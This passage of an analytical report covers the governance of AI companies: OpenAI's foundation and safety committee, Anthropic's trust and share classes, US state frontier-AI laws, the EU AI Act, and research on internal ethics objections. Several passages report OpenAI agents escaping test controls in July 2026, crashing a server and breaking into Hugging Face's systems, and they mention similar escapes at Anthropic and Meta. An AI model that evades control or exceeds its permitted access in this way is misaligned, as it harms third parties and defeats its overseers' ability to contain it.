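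However, trust and safety are hard to separate completely. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and had not told it beforehand about the release of ChatGPT. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, the directors could not have judged whether OpenAI's products were safe, because part-time directors learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive.

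The crisis is therefore evidence of what happens when directors defy both staff and investors, but only weak evidence of whether they would stop a dangerous product. These directors acted without a public explanation, a permanent successor or the support of senior managers, and better preparation might have saved them. But any board that dismisses a popular founder will face employees whose shares may lose value as a result.

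In return for being reinstated, Altman accepted the investigation and stayed off the board until it had finished. He rejoined the board in March 2024, and later that year the company began planning to free its business from the nonprofit altogether.

### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

That plan could proceed only if two state attorneys general didn't object, because attorneys general supervise charities in America. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". After she and California's attorney general intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

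The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received a 26 per cent stake in the business, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

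The foundation controls the business through a special class of shares, Class N, regardless of the size of its stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the foundation's board alone appoints the business's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum doesn't give it sole power to do so, and Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, calls the right "non-exclusive". Another shareholder with that right could remove a director but not appoint a replacement. The business also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares that vote on directors.

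The agreement is stricter on safety than Delaware's ordinary balancing test. When the business's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. A director who voted to launch a dangerous product because a delay would lose a quarter's revenue would violate the company's charter.

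The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power. Executives normally decide on releases, but this committee can require changes to a product or halt its release, even if the product meets the thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework. A contract between the foundation and the business is supposed to give it "an effective approval right" over safety matters. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has no seat on the business's board, but he may attend its meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its members.

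There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. OpenAI reported in 2024 that the committee had examined the safety assessment of the o1 model. In May 2026 Kolter testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's statement that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. It had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and he said nobody had pushed back. But Kolter didn't identify the models or the dangers, and the public doesn't know how long the delays lasted. Holding up a release for a week to read another test report would be a weak test of the committee's power.

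In its best-known delay, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). By that account, managers acted on their staff's advice, so the committee may not have needed to overrule anybody.

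### Can the foundation's directors oversee themselves?

Supporters of the restructuring can point out that few companies let a charity's committee stop a product. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal gave the committee a "pretty active role". Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert quoted by Stokel-Walker, considers the deal stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the foundation mainly giving out grants. Taylor (2025), who chairs both boards, adds in *Built to benefit everyone* that as the business succeeds, the foundation will have more to spend on curing disease and protecting society from AI's dangers.

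Taylor's argument is also a reason for doubt. The foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and the warrant makes rapid growth even more valuable to it. This can influence the vote of a director who isn't greedy but sincerely believes that the money will save lives. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint that a fair deal would have given the nonprofit more than half of the business. That might have been fairer to the nonprofit, but it would also have given it more to gain from growth.

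A more immediate problem is that when the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the business. The foundation is supposed to replace the business's directors if they neglect the mission, but most of the foundation's directors would have to vote to replace themselves. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid "fragmented governance", and two boards that constantly disagreed could paralyse a company. The safeguard it agreed with California for directors who sit on both boards is annual training on their duties to each.

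OpenAI also promised that a second foundation director would leave the business's board within a year. Instead, in July 2026 it added two people to both boards, each of whom ran a prominent OpenAI customer. In September, a month before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a respected AI alignment researcher who had led that work at OpenAI until 2021. He joined the safety committee and attends the business's board meetings only as an observer. His appointment gives Delaware the two directors it asked for who don't sit on the business's board. However, California's memorandum refers to a "current" director moving to the foundation's board alone, which suggests that an existing director was meant to leave the business's board. Appointing Christiano didn't reduce the number of people who serve on both.

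The safety committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. At the trial where Kolter testified, Taylor described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the business as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The coalition reads this as a sign that the foundation's leaders do not see oversight as the foundation's job. That reading may be unfair, because Taylor was answering a question about research staff. But a part-time committee without staff depends on the business to tell it what is going wrong.

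The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 shows why that matters. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to a test in late June and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, staff repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The committee oversees safety decisions like these, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about them at the time. OpenAI has assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

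If the foundation fails in its duties, very few people can make it act. California's attorney general can take disputes over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. Private lawsuits look less promising. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable mission, but KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that a federal jury had sided with OpenAI and that Musk planned to appeal.

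The agreement can also change. The foundation's board can give up its Class N shares, and it must give California only 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. California's attorney general could use that time to go to court, but he might also agree to new terms. Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI will ask both states to modify the deal if its structure lowers the price investors will pay in a public share sale. The attorneys general are elected, and their successors may care less about AI or more about keeping a large employer in California.

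### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave the power to appoint directors to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which dates from 2023. The trust has places for five trustees, who may not have a financial interest in the company. Its power grew in stages as the company aged and raised money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, the trust now elects and can remove a majority of the directors, four of seven.

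The prospectus divides the company's stock into five classes, of which it offers only Class A to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote | No |
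| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders therefore choose the other three directors and win any ordinary shareholder vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares the arrangement to that of the New York Times, where one family's shares elect most of the board. The structure was meant to protect the founders from pressure by outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. If the founders are committed to safety, it also helps them keep the company cautious. But they own ordinary shares too, so control moves from one group that gains from growth to a smaller group that also gains from it but has said it will resist that incentive.

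The trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, but the trust itself appointed its newest member, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, according to Anthropic. Trustees serve one-year terms, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

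The trust has less direct power than OpenAI's safety committee, because it cannot halt a model. Frazier also found no explicit requirement in the prospectus that managers defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The trust must therefore act through directors who make their own decisions, though it can remove them if it is dissatisfied.

The trust has not always held even its majority on the board. In early October 2026, loops found that one of the trust's four seats was vacant, so its directors held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The three directors were Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. They are experienced and independent-minded business leaders, but none made his name in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026),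 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

### Who can overrule the trustees

The main dispute about Anthropic's trust has been over who can change or abolish it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by people who helped design the trust, disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell how large the majority had to be or whether a few big investors could assemble it. On this argument, trustees who know investors can abolish the trust may never do anything investors strongly dislike.

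One good reason to have some way of overriding the trustees is that nobody elects them, and five people who misunderstood the technology could ruin a company or let a less careful one take the lead. If nobody could remove them, the public would have to hope that their judgment stayed sound.

The share sale appears to have changed who can overrule the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can now do so if they act together, and the trust will gain effective control only once enough founders have left. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because several parties must agree. This should reassure people who feared that Amazon, Google or a group of hedge funds would abolish the trust. Founders and employees have also spent years working for a company that talks constantly about safety, and many presumably joined for that reason.

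OpenAI's crisis is a reason to be less reassured. An alliance of a popular chief executive and almost the entire staff beat the directors within five days, without any legal right to do so. Anthropic's rules appear to give a similar alliance a lawful way to win. The employees who vote on Class E shares may also hold ordinary shares, which could lose value if the trustees delayed an important model.

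A paper described by Fortune in June concluded that Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's, but that neither company had resolved the conflict between mission and money. That judgement is reasonable if the main worry is conflicted directors, since Anthropic's trustees have no stake and don't sit on the board they appoint. OpenAI's structure works better in an emergency, because its committee can stop a release without replacing anybody first. Two attorneys general can also demand an explanation from OpenAI, while Anthropic's trust was never a charity that the public could claim to own. OpenAI could improve its structure considerably by filling most of the foundation's board with people who don't also sit on the company's board, and Anthropic could give its trustees a right to delay a release.

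### The companion chatbot before the directors

Suppose the chatbot company is a public benefit corporation whose investors elect the board. In the fourth week, the chief executive shows the directors the tester's results. Their duties allow them to delay the launch or approve it. A director who wants to delay has little to fear from a lawsuit, but the investors can vote her out at the next election.

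If the company had OpenAI's structure, the chatbot might not reach the safety committee automatically, because it threatens no mass casualties. The committee's chair would receive the same papers as the business's directors, but those papers might not mention the launch if the chief executive had approved it himself. If the tester wrote to the chair directly, an executive might argue that emotional dependence isn't a safety matter, and OpenAI has never published its definition of one. But OpenAI's memorandum with California includes a promise to reduce risks to "teens and others", which would make that argument awkward when the subject is self-harm.

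The committee has no staff to repeat the test, so it asks the company for full transcripts of the conversations, which alone could delay the launch. Its members can consider the lonely users who will have to wait, because the mission is to benefit everyone, but they aren't allowed to consider what the delay costs shareholders. If they halt the launch until the bot passes a second test and the chief executive goes ahead anyway, the foundation can replace the directors who allowed it, though those same directors would be most of the people voting. The attorney general could go to court, but probably only after the bot was on sale.

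Under Anthropic's structure, the tester's best hope is the four directors the trust elected. If she can reach a trustee, the trustee can ask them to put the launch on the agenda, and four votes are enough to order a delay. If one seat is empty, the vote may tie at three to three, and under the rules in force before Anthropic's share sale, the chief executive would decide. The trustees could fill the empty seat or remove a director who voted to launch, but they would need to find a suitable replacement within the remaining two weeks.

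The founders might decide that trustees who would dismiss a director over a chatbot had become a danger to the company. They would then need the employees' votes to overrule the trust. The four engineers who had been considering whether to refuse to launch the chatbot would gain a formal say, but only on whether to weaken the trustees trying to delay the launch.

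## The case that only law makes internal governance binding

The founders in the last example could overrule the trustees because the company's own documents allowed it. Sceptics of internal governance expect companies to override any restraint they place on themselves in a similar way. They compare a company that can cancel its own safety rule to a borrower who can cancel her own debt and so doesn't really owe anything. They want legislatures to write the rules, and courts or regulators to enforce them.

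Mittelstadt, who compared AI principles with medical ethics, recommended licensing the developers of high-risk AI so that they, like doctors, could lose the right to practise. Wagner feared that voluntary ethics would replace such laws. Later events have mostly supported them both. Google deleted its list of forbidden applications and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and neither company needed outside permission. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute urges Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments", but the institute cannot hold the company to its old promise.

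Competition makes such promises harder to keep. Suppose two rivals have chatbots with the same fault, and each would accept a three-month delay if the other did too. If only one delays, it loses customers to the other, and the public gets a faulty chatbot anyway. Each company therefore has a reason to launch unless a law requires both to wait.

An agreement between the rivals might achieve the same thing, but it could get them sued. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Four paying subscribers to AI products soon filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The subscribers may well lose, but a cautious lawyer would still see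 a legal risk in such an agreement.

In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd described why ethics staff find it hard to resist these pressures from inside. They interviewed people in Silicon Valley whose job was to handle ethical problems. The interviewees' colleagues tended to assume that clever engineers could work out ethics for themselves, that a tool or checklist could solve most problems, and that the market set the limits of what a company could do. An ethics specialist in such a company can argue for a better way to build a profitable product, but will struggle to argue against building it.

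### Law also needs people inside the company

Defenders of internal governance accept much of this but doubt that law alone is enough. Writing about discrimination by algorithms in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Katyal argued that legislators were reluctant to act and that companies held the information a regulator would need. She recommended codes of conduct, written assessments of a system's likely effects on people, and protection for whistleblowers, but she did not oppose regulation.

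Legislators have become less reluctant to regulate AI. By July 2026 American states had introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). But companies still know far more about their models than any government does, which affects what a law can sensibly require.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's law by a team led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warns that legislating too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. The report supports letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while the state checks their claims. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI, which is a reason to read its case for relying on companies with some care. The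 approach still makes practical sense, because a regulator that asks for a risk assessment will get a useful one only if someone in the company knows how to make it.

A legal order can even create an internal governance body. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, accused it of breaking an earlier order on privacy. The settlement also required regular outside assessments and an independent privacy committee on the company's board of directors, with members chosen by other independent directors. The committee looks like those that companies set up voluntarily, but Facebook could not dissolve it without breaking the order. In 2023, with the committee in place, the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the order.

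### Misleading claims about safety

American law forbids companies to mislead customers about how safe their products are, though it seldom requires them to have an ethics board. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the FTC must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, but it need not prove that the company meant to deceive them. Only the FTC can sue under this act. For a first offence it usually obtains an order to stop, with conditions that can last 20 years, and each later breach can cost the company more than $50,000.

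States have similar laws. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten claims, four of them for deceptive and unfair practices. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that by September the state was also trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

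California sued OpenAI in November over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court agrees, OpenAI's voluntary assurances will have helped make it liable.

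The complaint relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The first lets the attorney general seek up to $2,500 per violation, and the second lets a court order a company to end a danger to the public. A private person can sue under the unfair competition law only after losing money or property, and can recover only what the company took. The attorney general can also subpoena internal records that an advisory board would see only if the company chose to share them. He accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, OpenAI handed over "a smattering of publicly available information" together with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

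Injured users and their families can sue for negligence or a defective product. They must show that the product caused the injury, which may be difficult if the user was already ill, but a jury can award far more than a statutory fine. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Sam Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of GPT-4o testing into a week. Seven suits filed in November 2025 also alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). If plaintiffs can prove that managers ignored an internal objection, the objection becomes evidence that the company knew of the danger.

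One obvious weakness of deception law is that a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. It could remove every safety claim from its website without changing the product, and a regulator would have much less basis for a case.

### Directors' duty of oversight

Directors of a Delaware company must make a good-faith effort to oversee its compliance with the law. If they don't, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The shareholders must first persuade the court that the board could not fairly decide whether to bring the case itself. They must then show bad faith, either because the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems or because they knowingly ignored its warnings. The judge in the 1996 *Caremark* decision, which established the duty, called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in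 corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

Two later cases got further. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed in 2019 because the shareholder had plausibly alleged that the board had no committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a similar suit over Boeing's 737 Max to proceed after two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. In both cases safety was central to the business, and the plaintiffs said the directors had left it to managers. A company whose main product is a chatbot would struggle to argue that the chatbot's safety is not central to its business.

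But the duty is mainly about obeying the law, so directors who knowingly approve a dangerous but lawful product will usually escape liability. A statute such as California's SB 53 could change that for the largest developers. If the law requires a company to follow its own safety framework, directors who never ask whether it does are neglecting a legal obligation as well as a risk. That argument is largely untested, and the people closest to the danger can rarely use it because only shareholders can bring the claim. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is about companies that adopt AI, describes a similar problem in other common law countries, where employees have very little ability to enforce directors' duty to act in the company's best interests.

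### What investors can sue over

Securities law protects people who buy and sell a company's shares. Investors who sue for fraud must show that the company misled them about an important fact, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue without showing that anyone lost money. In 2024 two investment firms paid the SEC a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI.

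People who buy shares in a public offering have an easier case if the registration documents were false, because they don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. This has applied to Anthropic since November. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. The warning is useful to investors, and it also protects Anthropic from the complaint that it hid the risk.

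General statements about ethics are a poor basis for a securities case. When Hewlett-Packard's chief executive left after breaking its code of ethics, shareholders argued that the company had misled them by publishing and promoting the code. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because the code expressed aspirations and did not guarantee that everyone would follow it. A company therefore takes less legal risk by telling investors that it cares about safety than by telling them that a committee must approve every release, although the second statement is much more useful to them.

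### Statutes that make companies keep their own rules

California, New York and Illinois now require the largest developers to make specific commitments. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, describes the three laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls this an emerging consensus and identifies the same approach in Michigan and Massachusetts bills.

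The three laws cover similar companies. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Their heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (KPMG, 2026). A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, but it can miss a model that is just as dangerous but took less computing power to train.

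Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, leaves out information the law requires or makes false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and nobody else can sue for it.

New York's RAISE Act differs from California's SB 53 in "minor but meaningful ways" (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*). The act creates a state oversight office, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor's amendments brought it closer to California's law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

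New York's legislature originally required audits as well. That clause was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). This complicates the sceptics' case, because a company that can't withdraw a law may still be able to weaken it before it passes.

Illinois adopted the audits that New York had dropped. Its law, signed on 6 July 2026, requires an independent auditor to check each year whether a large developer follows its own framework. The auditor can report that a company broke its own rules, but the audit is not designed to fail a company for writing weak ones. The law firm Akerman compares the law to securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public to judge it.

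| Law | When framework duties begin | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | The attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | A state oversight office and the attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2028 | An independent auditor, every year |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office |

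The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which adds that the law's disclosure and whistleblower provisions start a year before the framework and audit duties.

The European Union's AI Act goes further because it sets obligations that companies don't write themselves. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks from those models. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model and normally bring in independent evaluators. Companies that don't sign must show compliance some other way.

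The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A profitable company could treat California's fine as a cost of doing business, but would find that much harder with Europe's. The Commission has held these powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to say how readily it will use them.

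### SB 53 in its first year

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made an early attempt to get SB 53 enforced. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had classified the model as High risk for cyberattacks, and Midas said the classification required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research.

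OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of Midas, said that SB 53 mostly required companies to choose a safety plan and be honest about it.

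Midas made a broader complaint in September. In May OpenAI had published the framework that SB 53 requires, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its older Preparedness Framework. It covers cyberattacks, weapons such as biological agents, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and describes risk tiers from one to three for most of them. Under the framework, OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk. But it had published no tiers for the major models it released between June and September, including GPT-6 Astra, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

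OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53. It had published evaluations of these models under the Preparedness Framework. Midas pointed out that the older framework has no category for loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face attack had just illustrated.

The complaint is fairly strong. SB 53 requires the largest developers, when they release a new frontier model, to publish a summary of the risk assessments they make under their framework. OpenAI may have assessed loss of control without publishing the result, or it may not have assessed it at all. It could argue that its published tests cover loss of control, and its framework describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory". As far as is publicly known, the state has not ruled on either of Midas's complaints.

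The July incidents exposed a different problem. Under SB 53, a loss of control generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or physically injures someone. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they create an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems without hurting anybody, and the state said the attack fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, and that those did not trigger the law either.

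OpenAI's framework may not have covered the test in any case. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models its staff use. A company that decides how far its legally binding rules extend can leave out the stage at which something goes wrong. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's stricter bill in 2024 instead of vetoing it.

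In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, although it had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen their security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes a technology executive, Darren Kimura, who warned that the cost could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals but accepted that the protections might be necessary. His objection is a good reason to keep the revenue threshold, which spares small developers, but it doesn't justify leaving dangerous tests unregulated.

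In September Newsom signed California laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. On 18 November he proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, a limit on AI that improves itself and emergency powers to shut systems down (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). The proposals would answer the complaint that companies choose their own standards. But Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor and the legislature will decide what happens to them.

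### The White House commitment

The federal government has preferred promises to legislation. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Donald Trump. It calls for controls to monitor each model's abilities and behaviour, staff with enough power to oversee them, independent audits, and an independent board-level committee to review the findings. Supporters of internal governance have wanted similar reforms for years.

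Nobody announced a way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the agreement as a start. Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills, so Congress did not add penalties.

The commitment is harder to withdraw quietly than a company's own policy, because six companies made it in public with a president present. If one of them falsely advertised that independent auditors had checked its models, the FTC or a state could treat that as deception. But a company that publicly left the agreement would break no law. Facebook's privacy committee, a similar structure, was created by an order that carried penalties. An AI company's new committee would be much stronger with the same backing.

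### The companion chatbot and the law

Suppose the chatbot company's website calls the bot safe for people going through a hard time. The tester's results suggest this is false, so the FTC or the state attorney general could sue for deception once the bot is on sale. The company's lawyers see the problem in the second week and delete the sentence. That makes such a case much harder to bring, but the bot still draws users further into self-harm.

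Securities law gives the head of the product even less to worry about, unless the company has told investors that its safety staff approve every launch. If it has, and the share price falls after a death, investors may argue that the company misled them. SB 53 probably won't help, because the bot harms people one at a time. In Europe, the AI Act bans AI that uses manipulative techniques or exploits people's age or disability in ways that cause significant harm, but the company would argue that its bot is merely friendly.

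California's companion chatbot law is the most likely to delay the launch, because it regulates the danger the tester has found. A user injured because the company lacks the required self-harm protocol can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In September 2026 California added Adam's Law, which requires crisis protocols, parental controls and outside child safety audits. The company could write a protocol that does little, but a lawyer would have trouble defending one that the company's own tests had shown to fail.

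That law also changes the directors' position. Under the business judgment rule, they could have approved a risky but lawful bot. But if they launch after reading evidence that the company lacks a working protocol, a shareholder can argue that they knowingly let it break the law. The tester owns some shares, so in principle she could sue, but only after the damage was done, and the case would probably take years.

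None of these authorities is likely to act before the launch date, so someone inside the company has to raise the legal requirement. The reviewers can send the tester's results to the company's chief lawyer, who tells the chief executive that he may overrule his reviewers but can't authorise a violation of the law. When the head of the product objects that a rival will launch first, the lawyer replies that the rival has to meet the same requirement in California.

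## Do internal objections change what companies do?

Unlike the lawyer in the last example, who could point to a statute, most people who object inside an AI company can only point to a risk. Supporters of review processes and employee power expect a well-documented objection to change some decisions. Sceptics expect companies to reject it whenever accepting it would significantly hurt the business. Both sides can name cases, so this section begins with research that covers many companies.

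### What the research can show

The broadest evidence is still the August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, in which more than 120 of 161 studies mention that companies often give responsible AI work a low priority. The team started with 45 papers it already knew, searched databases, and followed citations until it found no new papers. It kept only peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2025.

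Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys and 26 ran workshops. Only three observed and questioned people as they worked, and two ran controlled experiments. An interview can show that a reviewer felt overruled, but not what the company would have done if she had said nothing. A company could find out by introducing a new review process in a random half of its product teams and comparing what the two halves changed before launch.

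The figure of 120 has limits too. It counts studies that mention the problem, and two studies may have drawn participants from the same company, so it doesn't show how many companies have the problem or how often it affects the decision to launch. Only nine studies included participants from Asia, so the review provides little evidence about Chinese developers. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft's research arm, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they were partly assessing their own field's work.

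The same review found that roles and procedures had become more formal. In 2023, Vaast went back to 26 practitioners she had interviewed in 2020, and they thought people now took AI ethics more seriously. Some companies have made good documentation part of employees' performance targets.

But a formal duty doesn't always come with the means to carry it out. Some companies in finance, recruitment and health care, which already had privacy and discrimination laws, required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Legal pressure may therefore give internal objections less weight than some people expect, because a company can respond by adding a step to its procedures and leaving it understaffed.

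### Who carries the risk of objecting

An older study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), describes in more detail how objections fail to change decisions. It drew on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and on about 40 hours at industry talks and conferences. The ethics staff said their colleagues were generally friendly and keen to help, but problems arose when a recommendation would take time or delay a launch.

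Ethics specialists struggled to prove their worth in companies that rewarded measurable results, because a harm that never happened doesn't show up in metrics. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. A specialist might spend months winning over a product manager who then moved to another team.

These staff had little formal authority, so they had to rely on persuasion and were personally blamed for being difficult. Ali and colleagues found that individuals took on great personal risk when they raised ethical problems, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. More recently, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three employees whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 allege that it punished them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers, while the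 company says they mishandled sensitive information.

This result is a good reason to have review processes, which can turn one employee's complaint into an office's routine finding. It is also a reason not to judge a company by how pleasant its managers are about ethics, since the interviewees met plenty of goodwill but it didn't get their recommendations adopted.

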